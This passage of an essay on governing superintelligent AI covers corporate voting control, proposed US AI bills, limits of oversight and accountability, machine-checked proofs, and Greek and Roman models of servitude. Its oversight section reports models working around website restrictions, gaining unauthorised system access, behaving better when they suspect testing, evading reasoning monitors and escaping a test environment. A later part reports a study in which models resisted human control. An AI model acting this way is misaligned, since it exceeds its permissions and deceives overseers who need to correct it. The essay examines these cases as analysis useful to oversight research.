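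Anthropic's seven founders hold a far larger share of the votes than of the company's stock. Each owns about 240 million shares, and other figures in the filing imply that this is roughly 1.4% of the company. Together they own about a tenth. If they gave away 80% of their shares, as they have promised, they would own about 2% together and still have 50.1% of the vote. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that their stake would have given them only a limited voice without the extra votes.

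There are some checks on the founders. If most of them can't agree on how to use their share of the votes, it follows the split in the public's votes. They lose this share if fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 days. The trust's power to choose most directors has no expiry date, but Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the filing, that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

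So on paper, a small number of people control Anthropic, rather than any single person. Voting rights are also only one source of power, because shareholders don't train the models or hold the passwords. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Most of the staff then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had no formal control over the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman was back within a week. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that capital prevails over a company's mission when the two conflict. But employees also had a lot of influence, because OpenAI couldn't build AI without them. A walkout would be a much smaller threat if AIs did the research.

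### What three bills would let the US government do

Government is the obvious check on a company's owners. In September 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

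| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| What companies must do | Meet safety standards that the government sets | Get approval before releasing a model | Submit to evaluation, but without binding federal safety standards |

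The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, also lists civil penalties and describes the bill as a floor that states could build on. The other two bills also leave stronger state laws in force. This is a change for the FRONTIER Act, because the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte had promoted the original version as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

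On Davidson's account, the most important difference is when the testing happens. The SAFE AI Act covers models before a company uses them internally as well as before it releases them. A law that required approval only for release could miss a model a company kept for itself. But most of the Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, AIs could have replaced human researchers by then. The emergency power to halt a model, however, would apply almost at once.

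These powers would restrain a company's owners more than they would restrain a president. The Commerce Secretary works for the president, who could threaten to block a company's next model unless the company supplied the army with AIs that never questioned an order. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process, which would help if courts could quickly overturn a decision to block a model. An evaluator might also approve a model for doing exactly what it was told, even though a would-be dictator would want that quality most.

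### Obedience and protection against tyranny

An AI that obeys its owner perfectly would make a human takeover easier, but being able to refuse makes it harder to control. How serious this conflict is depends on what the AI does after it refuses.

| How the AI responds to orders | If its owner tries to seize power | If the AI's own values are bad |
|---|---|---|
| It obeys every order | It helps | The owner can correct it |
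| It refuses some orders but accepts shutdown and retraining | It delays the owner | The owner can correct it |
| It refuses some orders and resists shutdown | It might stop the owner | Perhaps nobody can correct it |

The option in the middle row is the best of the three and is close to what Anthropic asks of Claude. It gives people roughly the protection that South Korea's reluctant soldiers did, and the AI can still be switched off. But it has two weaknesses.

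The AI would have to recognise an attempt to seize power, which can be hard when both sides in a disputed election say they are defending the constitution. Suppose an AI handles a million government orders a year, and ten of them are part of a plot. If it spots nine of the ten and wrongly refuses one lawful order in a thousand, it will refuse about 1,009 orders, only nine of them correctly. A government couldn't work like that if every refusal were final. The AI could instead pass the orders it doubted to a judge outside the leader's control, who would review about three a day.

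The other weakness is that an owner could retrain the AI until it stopped refusing. Retraining could be quick and private, whereas a general who dismisses a disobedient colonel has to find another willing to give the order, and the rest of the army may hear about it. Corrigibility allows an owner to repair a faulty AI, but a dishonest owner could also use it to remove the AI's scruples.

One way to reduce the conflict is to make an AI easy to stop but hard to redirect. Any one of several independent bodies, such as a court, a regulator and the company, could switch it off, but all of them would have to agree before anyone changed whom it obeyed. Someone plotting to take control of the AI would then need accomplices in every body. This would slow down legitimate repairs, and one body could cause chaos by switching off an AI that hospitals relied on. The arrangement would therefore work best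 before people became too dependent on the AI.

### If nobody can direct the AI

People who worry about losing control of AI can reply that ownership matters only if the owner can direct what they own. If a superintelligence ignored everyone's orders, it would make no difference whether it belonged to seven founders, a government or the public. O'Sullivan's question about who decides is still the right one to ask before anyone builds the system, but it can't replace the question of whether people could control it afterwards.

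Who owns a superintelligence would matter more if people could control it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people can control it, and that if they can, there is a 40% chance that a small group uses it to seize power. The chance of losing control to the AI is then 50%, and the chance of a human takeover is 20%. If engineers raise the chance of control to 90% and all else stays the same, the chance of losing control falls to 10%, but the chance of a human takeover rises to 36%. The total risk still falls, from 70% to 46%. Laws that halved the 40% chance of misuse would then cut the total to 28%.

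The two dangers can also make each other worse. People planning a coup would have to give their AI the work that soldiers and officials had refused to do, and they could hardly ask those same soldiers and officials to monitor it. If the AI turned out to have aims of its own, the plotters would already have pushed aside most of the people who might have stopped it.

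## Whether people could hold a far more capable AI to account

A veto, a contract and a system of rival powers all work only if somebody can tell when an AI has done something wrong. A minister can't veto a mistake she doesn't notice, and a court can't enforce a contract if nobody can tell that the AI has broken it. Even people who would let an AI govern need some way to tell a good guardian from a bad one. Much of the disagreement over these arrangements therefore depends on the factual question of how well people could judge the work of an AI far more capable than they are.

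People often judge work they couldn't do themselves. A town council that knows nothing about engineering can hire a second engineer to inspect a new bridge. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, argues that such arrangements assume rulers and ruled have minds of roughly the same kind. Theorists of government have never had to state this assumption, he argues, because it has always held. A finance minister may know far more than a shopkeeper, but a patient shopkeeper with good advisers can follow the minister's reasons.

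### Rost's six tests

Rost applies six tests to a fairly modest form of AI rule, and an arrangement must pass all of them to be acceptable. One superintelligence gets authority over a single area, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty, and existing governments keep everything else. People can suspend or dissolve its role and must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so the arrangement's failures don't depend on the AI having bad motives.

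| Test | What it asks | Existing example | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | Sentencing software | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, make it explain itself and penalise it? | Central banks | Fails at present; better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Unsolved; depends on technical progress |
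| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its decisions? | The European Commission | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails; better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better institutions might help |

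Rost calls the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience structural, meaning they come from the arrangement itself and would occur no matter how engineers built the AI.

Courts' use of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, shows how people handle a smaller gap in ability. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS in sentencing, but required warnings about its limits and did not let it determine the sentence. Its developer kept the formula as a trade secret. Later research found that it predicted no better than untrained people who had a few facts about each case, so a judge could reasonably ignore it. If the software were right far more often than any judge, the freedom to ignore it would be worth much less, because doing so would usually lead to a worse decision.

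Central banks are easier to hold to account. Most voters wouldn't know how to set interest rates, but they can compare inflation with the bank's published target. Legislators, with economists on their staff, can question the bank's governor and appoint a different one when the term ends. This works because the people checking the bank understand enough economics to recognise a bad answer.

Limits on an AI's remit would be harder to keep. In the European Union, national parliaments can object to a draft law if they think countries should handle the matter themselves. Twelve did so in 2012 over a proposed law on collective action, such as strikes. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because it lacked support among member governments. If an AI policed a fishing treaty superbly, legislators might put it in charge of shipping as well, and then ports. In a crisis, it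 might act outside its remit and get approval afterwards because the action worked. It could also argue, perhaps correctly, that nobody can manage fish stocks without managing farm pollution. Each extension could be reasonable and democratic, but together they could leave elected governments with little to do.

Rost thinks that courts that can enforce written limits might contain this growth, and that several AIs checking each other might keep one breakdown from bringing down the whole system. Legitimacy and non-domination are harder, and Rost asks for new theory about what it would mean to contest the decisions of an agent that greatly outperforms you. New theory seems unlikely to solve the problem of non-domination, because Pettit's theory already implies that people in that position are dominated, and a better definition won't give them the way out they need.

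### Why separate checks fail together

Rost divides accountability into three parts. People must be able to see what an institution does, make it justify itself, and penalize it if the justification is bad. In ordinary institutions, one part can be weak without weakening the others. For example, a secretive central bank may still have to answer a committee's questions, and the legislature can replace its governor.

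Suppose three bodies each catch 80% of an institution's abuses. If they miss abuses independently, only one in 125 gets past all three. If they all rely on the same advisers and miss the same abuses, one in five gets through, and a fourth body that consults those advisers won't help.

Rost argues that a very large capability gap would push every check towards the second case. For example, if an AI designed a country's flood defences, a committee could ask for its reasons but couldn't tell whether they were good. Auditors could count the floods, but only the AI could estimate how many there would have been under another plan. A court could impose a penalty, but only if the committee or the auditors established that something had gone wrong. The three bodies look separate, but they all depend on people being able to evaluate the AI's work.

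Some checks don't require people to understand what the AI is doing. Its mandate could expire after five years, or a law could cap the electricity it may use. Voters often dismiss a government without being able to say exactly what it got wrong. If the AI couldn't get round them, such checks would hold up better than committees and audits when the AI is far more capable than the people overseeing it. But they would stop good and bad AIs alike, and people still wouldn't know which kind they had when the mandate expired.

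### Reasoning people can't see and reasoning they couldn't follow

Rost distinguishes *opacity* from *incomprehensibility*. Reasoning is opaque if people have no access to it, as with the secret formula in COMPAS. Much of what happens inside a neural network is also opaque, because researchers lack the tools to interpret it, though they may develop them. Reasoning is incomprehensible if people couldn't follow it even with complete access and plenty of time. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it because the judge thinks the way the reader does.

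Opacity, where an AI's reasoning is hidden from people, is an engineering problem. The failure of legitimacy is structural only if people couldn't understand the reasoning even when shown it. Rost expects this to be true of a superintelligence, because its advantage would come from mental operations that people can't perform. An AI that used only reasoning people could follow would lose that advantage.

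That may be true of some of its work, but an AI can also outperform people by doing ordinary things on a huge scale. It might read ten million bank statements and find the three that prove a fraud. No person could do that search, but any juror could read the three statements. So a wide capability gap doesn't necessarily mean that people couldn't follow the result. Rost accepts that the verdict on legitimacy would change substantially if the problem turned out to be opacity.

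A critic could also object that the result is circular, because the tests come from democratic theory, which expects citizens to understand and contest decisions, and Rost applies them to something that by definition exceeds human understanding. Rost replies that the tests give different results for different institutions, since central banks largely pass on accountability while sentencing software partly fails on legitimacy. This reply isn't strong, because the tests could distinguish between those institutions even if a superintelligent AI was bound to fail them.

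Rost's better reply is to state the commitments behind the tests openly and ask, for each failure, whether the fault lies with AI rule or with the theory. Read this way, the paper shows only that if people can't evaluate an AI's work, their usual checks will fail together. No one yet knows how much of a superintelligence's work people could evaluate.

### When checking is easier than producing

Finding an answer can be far harder than checking it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,633, but they could quickly confirm by hand that 89 × 97 is correct. If enough of a superintelligence's work were like this, people could hold it to account without being able to do the work themselves.

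An extreme example from mathematics is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released in November 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematics library, ran several independent checks and certified the proof the day after its release.

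People had to trust the checking program, which did not come from Claude, rather than Claude itself. They also had to be sure that the theorem in the file was really the Riemann hypothesis, because a dishonest prover could prove something easier and give it the same name. But people had settled the wording in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that wrote a formal statement of the hypothesis for the library before anyone had proved it. The capability gap between Claude and its readers hardly mattered, because people had written the statement to be proved and a simple program could check the proof.

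### The Silicon Leviathan

The mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026) thinks this kind of checking lacks something important. He wrote *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* in response to an earlier result, OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. About ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It came with 616,000 lines of Lean, and when Gamburd wrote, nobody had publicly said they had read all 166 pages.

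Gamburd separates a *demonstration*, which shows a person why something is true, from a *certificate*, which only makes certain that it is true. For three centuries mathematicians got both at once, because the only way to make a theorem certain was to convince a human reader. He doesn't object to computers helping with a proof that somebody still understands, but he fears a proof that no one could understand in a lifetime. The turning point, he writes, would be "the day *we accept one*", when journals publish such a proof and other mathematicians build on it. They would then hold the theorem as medieval laypeople held articles of faith, on the authority of those who could question the oracle. His title refers to Hobbes, whose sovereign decides what counts as a miracle.

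Gamburd acknowledges that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have never checked. He compares that trust to a promissory note, which anyone with the training could redeem by reading the proof. If the proof were unreadable, no one could redeem the note. He also warns that the models' training does not favour readable proofs, because the checking program rewards readable and unreadable proofs equally.

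The comparison with religious authority goes too far. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun a Lean proof or write a different program to check it, whereas a believer can't check a revelation this way. Proofs can also be shortened. Within five days of the Riemann proof, there was a version of 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of the original's length, and an outside mathematician's computer checks confirmed both versions. At ten seconds a line, the shorter one would take about 26 eight-hour days to read, so a determined person could get through it, though not necessarily understand it.

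Gamburd's distinction matters more in politics, because citizens have to live under a law as well as believe things about it. Suppose an AI drafts a tax law and attaches an unreadable proof that no household below a certain income will pay more. People could reasonably accept the proof if they could read the law and the statement it proves. But if the law itself were unreadable, they couldn't reasonably accept it, because nobody would know how to obey it or when an official had broken it.

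Gamburd hopes that mathematicians still decide what counts as mathematics and can refuse a proof that nobody can follow. Voters could likewise refuse policies that no one can explain to them, but refusing would often do more harm than it does in mathematics, because a problem such as a flood can't be put off until somebody understands the policy.

### How much of politics a machine could check

Machine checking already works for some kinds of rules. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud computing business uses Lean to verify Cedar, the system in which it writes rules about who may access what. Public bodies write many rules of this kind, but other public questions are much harder to settle by mathematical proof.

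| Task for the AI | What people could check | What the check would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Write rules for access to medical records | A computer could prove that they admit only the patient's care team | Whether those are the right people to admit |
| Plan a bus timetable within a budget | The cost, and whether the buses run on time | Whether villages should get more buses and suburbs fewer |
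| Shorten hospital waiting lists | The length of the lists | Whether sick people got treatment or merely came off the list |
| Keep the peace for fifty years | Whether a war has started yet | Whether the plan was the reason, and what it gave away |

The difficulty grows down the table because what people want becomes harder to write down in a checkable form. Claude couldn't change what the Riemann hypothesis meant, but a hospital's managers want patients to be well, and the length of a waiting list is only a stand-in for that. Rost points out that a superintelligence might understand better than anyone how far such a measure differs from what people care about. It could then exploit the difference, or be the only one able to warn people about it.

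Much of the routine work of government resembles the first two rows, while most of what people argue about at elections resembles the last two or involves questions of value that no test could settle. It would make sense to give a superintelligence authority only where people can check the results, which is close to a restriction that Rost suggests. It could still advise on everything else. But people would have to enforce the boundary, and if the AI were successful, they would be under constant pressure to move it.

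### What recent models show about oversight

Models in use today can show how oversight works when the gap in capability between people and AI is smaller. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got round restrictions on real websites or submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did very little harm. According to a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum, in most of them Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

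People readily recognised this behaviour as wrong once they saw it, but they first had to find it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier inquiry into models that had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 records but left out some it should have included. The company noticed the gap only while preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator, and the missing records contained another incident. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At five minutes each, human review of those would take about 380 people a full year. The wider search found nothing else as serious, but this is reassuring only if Claude can be relied on to report misconduct by Claude models.

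Models can also detect when they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic did not publish the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that the scenarios were tests, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Upstox reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected scrutiny. Anthropic called the effect moderate and thought it could still find the important problems with other methods, including looking inside the model.

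OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. But its *system card*, the safety report that OpenAI published with it, also found more signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes the improvement harder to interpret, because the model may have behaved better only when it recognised a test.

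All this shows that oversight already depends on what a model is unable to do, not that current models are plotting anything. In a 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had dangerous goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. That argument is sensible for a model of limited ability, but nobody could make it about a superintelligence, which by definition would be better at strategy and social skills than the people assessing it.

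### Proposals to limit the gap

If oversight fails when AI gets too far ahead of people, people could try to limit its lead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Their reasoning is close to Rost's. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

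OpenAI wants shared limits because a company that slows down alone falls behind. In September one of its AI agents broke out of a closed test environment, and the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says made it lose ground to competitors. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism would be fair if the companies could raise the limits whenever they declared themselves ready, but much less fair if an outside body had to agree.

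A limit also needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, which shows how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. Researchers give the model passages it hasn't seen and record the probability *p* that it assigns to each word, or part of a word, that comes next. The average of −ln *p* is the model's *loss*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. If the model always gave the right word a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as though it were choosing at random among four words.

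Perplexity measures only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published scores show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of that progress came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because each divides text into pieces in its own way.

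Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures, calling OpenAI's disclosure valuable and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable and companies could game it. Kaplan adds that a limit on loss would push companies towards more *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that the limit wouldn't cover, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and get rewards for success.

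Perplexity also describes only the AI, but the gap between the AI and people depends on both. The same model would be easier to oversee if researchers invented better tools for inspecting it, and harder if the experts who understood it retired. OpenAI comes closer to what matters by saying that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which researchers could measure directly.

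### What evidence would settle the question

The most useful experiment would test whether overseers can find flaws that an AI has hidden. Researchers could have one AI write a hundred policy plans and another hide a harmful flaw in twenty of them. Auditors, economists and judges would then look for the flaws using any tools they liked, including other AIs. The researchers would repeat the exercise with more capable AIs hiding the flaws. If the overseers' success rate stayed steady as the AIs became more capable, people could be more confident about checking a superintelligence, but a sharp fall would justify Rost's pessimism.

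The same experiment could show whether separate checks miss the same flaws. If auditors and judges each missed 30% of the flaws independently, about 9% would get past both. If nearly 30% got past both, the second check would add almost nothing. Rost's theory predicts that the results would move from the first pattern towards the second as the AIs improved.

Another experiment could help to separate opacity from incomprehensibility. Researchers would give people full records of an AI's reasoning, the best available explanations and plenty of time, then ask them to predict its decisions in new cases. If their predictions kept improving as the tools for explaining the AI improved, the reasoning had been opaque. If the predictions stopped improving well short of success however good the tools became, that would suggest people couldn't follow the reasoning.

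These experiments could more easily reveal a problem than rule one out. Researchers can only plant flaws that they or their AIs can think of, and a superintelligence might think of others. It might also recognise the exercise and behave well until it was over. Nor could the experiments show whether a fifty-year plan was good. Success against one generation of AIs would not guarantee success against the next, so people would have to repeat the tests for each generation. METR needed eleven weeks to examine research at a single company, and a limit on the gap would have to hold for at least as long as the tests took.

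## Greek and Roman models of rule and service

Modern theories of accountability assume that people are political equals and that anyone with power over them has to justify it. Greek and Roman writers lived in societies that depended on slaves, and most of them took unequal power for granted. They asked more practical questions about it, such as who benefited from a ruler's power and who had to pay a slave's debts.

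### Aristotle's two questions

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle sorted governments in Book III of the *Politics* by how many people ruled and for whose benefit. He called rule for the common good kingship when one person ruled, aristocracy when a few did, and *polity* when many did. The bad forms, in which rulers served their own interests, were tyranny, oligarchy and democracy. He defined democracy as rule by the many for the benefit of the poor.

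Inoue (2026), in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, asks these questions about three possible futures: the singleton, the multipolar world, and an "ecosystem" in which AIs, people and companies all depend on one another. Each future can go well or badly, which gives six regimes. Inoue does not ask the question in the last column.

| Future | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Could people remove the rulers if it went well? |
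|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Monarchy, or a philosopher-king | Tyranny | Only if the AI allowed it |
| Multipolar world | Aristocracy | Oligarchy | Only the rulers that people still controlled |
| Ecosystem | Polity | Mob rule | Perhaps, while the AIs needed them |

Inoue prefers the ecosystem because an AI that wrecked the network would damage its own prospects. But that gives the AI a reason to protect only the parts of the network it needs, which might not include people.

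Aristotle himself gave a reason not to classify governments by the number of rulers alone. He thought oligarchy was rule by the rich, who happen to be few. If a city had 1,300 citizens and the 1,000 rich ones kept the 300 poor ones out of office, he wrote, nobody would call it a democracy. Eight billion people and a few hundred AIs would count as "the many" in Inoue's scheme, but if the AIs held nearly all the wealth and ability, their shared government would be an oligarchy by Aristotle's reasoning.

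Aristotle's scheme also counts a benevolent singleton as a good regime, whereas Pettit would call it domination. Aristotle's second question is about what the ruler aims at and leaves out whether anyone could stop a ruler whose aims changed. An essay on Aristotle from Technology and Society points out that benevolence is the master's choice, which might change at any moment. To tell a monarchy from a tyranny, people would also have to know what the AI was really aiming at, which would be the hardest thing for them to check.

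Aristotle considered a case very close to superintelligence. He imagined someone so far above everyone else in virtue and political ability that he would be like a god among men. Laws made for equals wouldn't suit him. A city could banish him, as Athens banished men it thought too powerful, or gladly obey him as king for life. Aristotle thought it would be absurd for the others to rule him, like claiming authority over Zeus. Banishing him resembles a ban on superintelligence, and obeying him resembles guardianship. Most AI companies say they want humans to stay in control, which is the option Aristotle dismissed.

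Aristotle thought people should obey a superior man, but he meant one who was outstandingly good as well as able. A superintelligence is superior in ability by definition but might have any values, so his argument wouldn't apply until somebody had shown that it was good. He also thought that a dinner guest judges the meal better than the cook does. People living under an AI's policies could likewise judge some of the results, though not those that take decades to appear.

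The scheme assumes a city whose members need each other. Aristotle wrote that anyone who needed nothing from other people must be either a beast or a god, and no part of a city. *Artificial Persons* (2026) asks whether this might be true of AIs, which could need electricity and computing power instead of food and shelter. The philosopher John Rawls thought fair cooperation arose among people who depend on each other. People and AIs might still compete for electricity, but that would not mean they needed each other's help.

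### Who would be the natural slave

Aristotle called a slave a living tool. Equitable Growth's *Aristotle* (2015) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that owners wouldn't want slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. The newsletter Changing Lanes reads this as a description of AI and of a life of "mastery without any corresponding servility". This is the most attractive version of the modern servant model, and it works as long as the AI remains a tool with no interests of its own.

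Aristotle also argued that some people were slaves by nature. He didn't deny that they were human, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery* (2019) notes. He thought they could understand reasons that somebody gave them but couldn't deliberate for themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If one party can plan and another can only follow, both do better when the planner rules, as the soul rules the body.
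2. Some people can only follow.
3. So slavery is just for those people and good for them.

If intelligence determines who rules, a superintelligence would be the master and people would be its slaves. People might understand some of its plans when it explained them but could never have produced them, which is close to how Aristotle described a natural slave.

In Aristotle's theory, a natural slave cannot deliberate at all, so a shopkeeper who runs her own life isn't a natural slave just because her neighbor plans better. This distinction offers little protection, though, because the stronger party usually decides who counts as able to deliberate. At Valladolid in 1550, the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used the theory to defend Spain's conquest of peoples in the Americas who had been governing themselves for centuries.

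It is better to reject the first step, because planning someone's life well doesn't give anyone a right to run it. People who say this to an AI can't then cite their own intelligence to justify commanding AIs. They need other grounds, such as the harm a badly trained AI could do or the lack of evidence that AIs have interests.

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, wrote three sets of principles for an AI's character. The "subordinate" set came from Aristotle's account of the natural slave, the "virtuous" set came from later versions of his account of how a free person flourishes, and the third set asked for helpful and harmless behaviour. They used AI to rewrite answers to fit each set and trained models on the results. They then asked small models whether they would endorse 779 statements about matters such as gaining power or escaping human monitoring,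 and put larger models in simulated workplaces where managers planned to replace them or limit what they could do.

The subordinate models showed the least power-seeking and the least resistance to human control, but they were also the most likely to help with harmful requests, such as making weapons or spreading misinformation. The virtuous models refused those requests much more reliably but were more likely to resist human control. In the translation in Macmillan's *Aristotle on Slavery*, the slave needs only enough virtue to keep cowardice or lack of self-control from spoiling his work, and a servant with only that much virtue will work as well for a bad master as for a good one.

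A high risk score doesn't mean that a model would hurt anyone. The virtuous principles praise independence, and a model could score as risky for defending its opinions or wanting to improve itself. Del Pinal and colleagues accept this. They suggest that a virtuous superintelligence might let people flourish "within domains 'suitable' for our capabilities", which is much the same as what Aristotle thought a good master did for his slaves.

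### How Roman law handled slaves in business

Roman owners used slaves to run shops, ships and estates, which was awkward for a legal system that classed slaves as things. As Özbay (2021) explains, slaves were property that could nonetheless think and make decisions. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that Roman law recognised every human being as *homo* but gave only some of them legal standing, and that it left the exact status of slaves vague. The rules for slaves in business developed roughly like this:

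1. A slave could own nothing and could not sue anyone.
2. The owner could let the slave manage a fund called a *peculium*, which might include money, a shop or even other slaves. In law it all still belonged to the owner.
3. At first, a contract bound only the people who made it. The owner kept the profits of a slave's deals and didn't have to pay the debts, so traders became reluctant to deal with slaves.
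4. The *praetors*, the magistrates in charge of lawsuits, then let creditors sue the owner. An owner who had ordered a deal, or had put the slave in charge of that kind of business, owed the whole debt. Otherwise the owner's liability stopped at the value of the fund, plus anything he had gained from the deal.
5. The owner could free the slave, which is called *manumission*, in a will or before a magistrate. Many slaves saved up in their peculium to buy their freedom. A slave formally freed by a citizen usually became a citizen too, but still owed the former owner respect and often some work.

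Suppose a slave manages a fund of 10,000 sesterces, all of it trading stock, and owes his owner 4,000. He buys grain for 15,000 on credit, most of it rots, and he can't pay.

| What the owner did | What the grain seller could recover |
|---|---|
| Ordered the purchase, or put the slave in charge of a grain business | 15,000 |
| Knew nothing about the trade | 6,000, because the owner's 4,000 came out of the fund first |
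| Knew nothing, but fed his household on 3,000 worth of the grain | 9,000 |
| Knew the slave was trading with the fund | About 7,900, because owner and seller shared the 10,000 in proportion to their claims |

Heine and Quintavalla (2023) count six of these remedies in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*. They think the variety is the main lesson for AI, because the Romans matched the owner's risk to how much freedom he gave the slave.

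### A peculium for AI

Legal scholars have borrowed from this system for some time. Andrew Katz asked in SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008) whether it could serve as a model for software that buys and sells. Ugo Pagallo later proposed a "digital peculium". Izumo takes up the idea in *Digital Specific Property of Robots* because it seems too early to make robots legal persons. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares the fund to money in escrow and suggests the law could require AI agents to have registered capital or insurance. A company that sold goods to an AI would then know there was money to pay for them.

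The limit on liability can also encourage recklessness. Suppose an owner expects to make $2 million from an AI with a fund of $1 million, and there is a 1% chance that the AI will do $1 billion of damage. The average damage is $10 million, but the cap reduces the owner's average loss to $10,000, so the owner goes ahead. The Roman rule on orders is safer. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that a master who had ordered a transaction was fully liable for it, and a modern law could make owners fully liable for any task they assigned to an AI.

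Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, is sceptical of comparing AIs to slaves. He argues that legislators can already create companies and other structures with limited liability, and that long-discarded slave laws are not the strongest argument for creating more. He wants people to stay responsible for what their AIs do. If a driverless car were a legal person with no assets, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which could not pay damages.

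Roman law also assumed that a slave had an owner whom creditors could find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that an AI's owner might die while the AI kept running, or hide behind a chain of anonymous companies. An AI that lost its registration might copy itself and return under a new name, as directors sometimes close an indebted company and open another. The paper therefore suggests making some AIs legal persons, so that courts have something to penalise. Maritime law does this with ships, whose owners may be on the other side of the world. But a superintelligence might be much harder for a court to detain than a ship in port.

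The comparison is weakest on control, because violence kept Roman slaves obedient, not the peculium. In AD 61 a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, the prefect of Rome, and the Senate insisted on executing all of the roughly 400 slaves in his household. Rome needed two years and a large army to crush the revolt that Spartacus led in 73 BC. Rules about the peculium divided losses between free people who had the army on their side. Chesterman similarly argues that licences, lawsuits and penalties in modern law all depend on the state being able to force people to obey, and that a superintelligence might be able to avoid that. He thinks people may eventually have to ask whether AIs "will recognize us".

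Legal scholars who write about AI have paid less attention to manumission, the freeing of slaves, though it gave owners a peaceful way to end their power and gave slaves a reason to cooperate until then. Anthropic's hope of extending Claude's autonomy as trust grows somewhat resembles manumission. But a freed slave usually became an ordinary citizen with little power over anyone else. Pallas was one of a few exceptions. He ran the emperor Claudius's finances and became one of the richest men in Rome, until the next emperor, Nero, dismissed him and later had him killed. People who freed a superintelligence and then regretted it might not be able to dismiss it.

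### The Roman dictatorship

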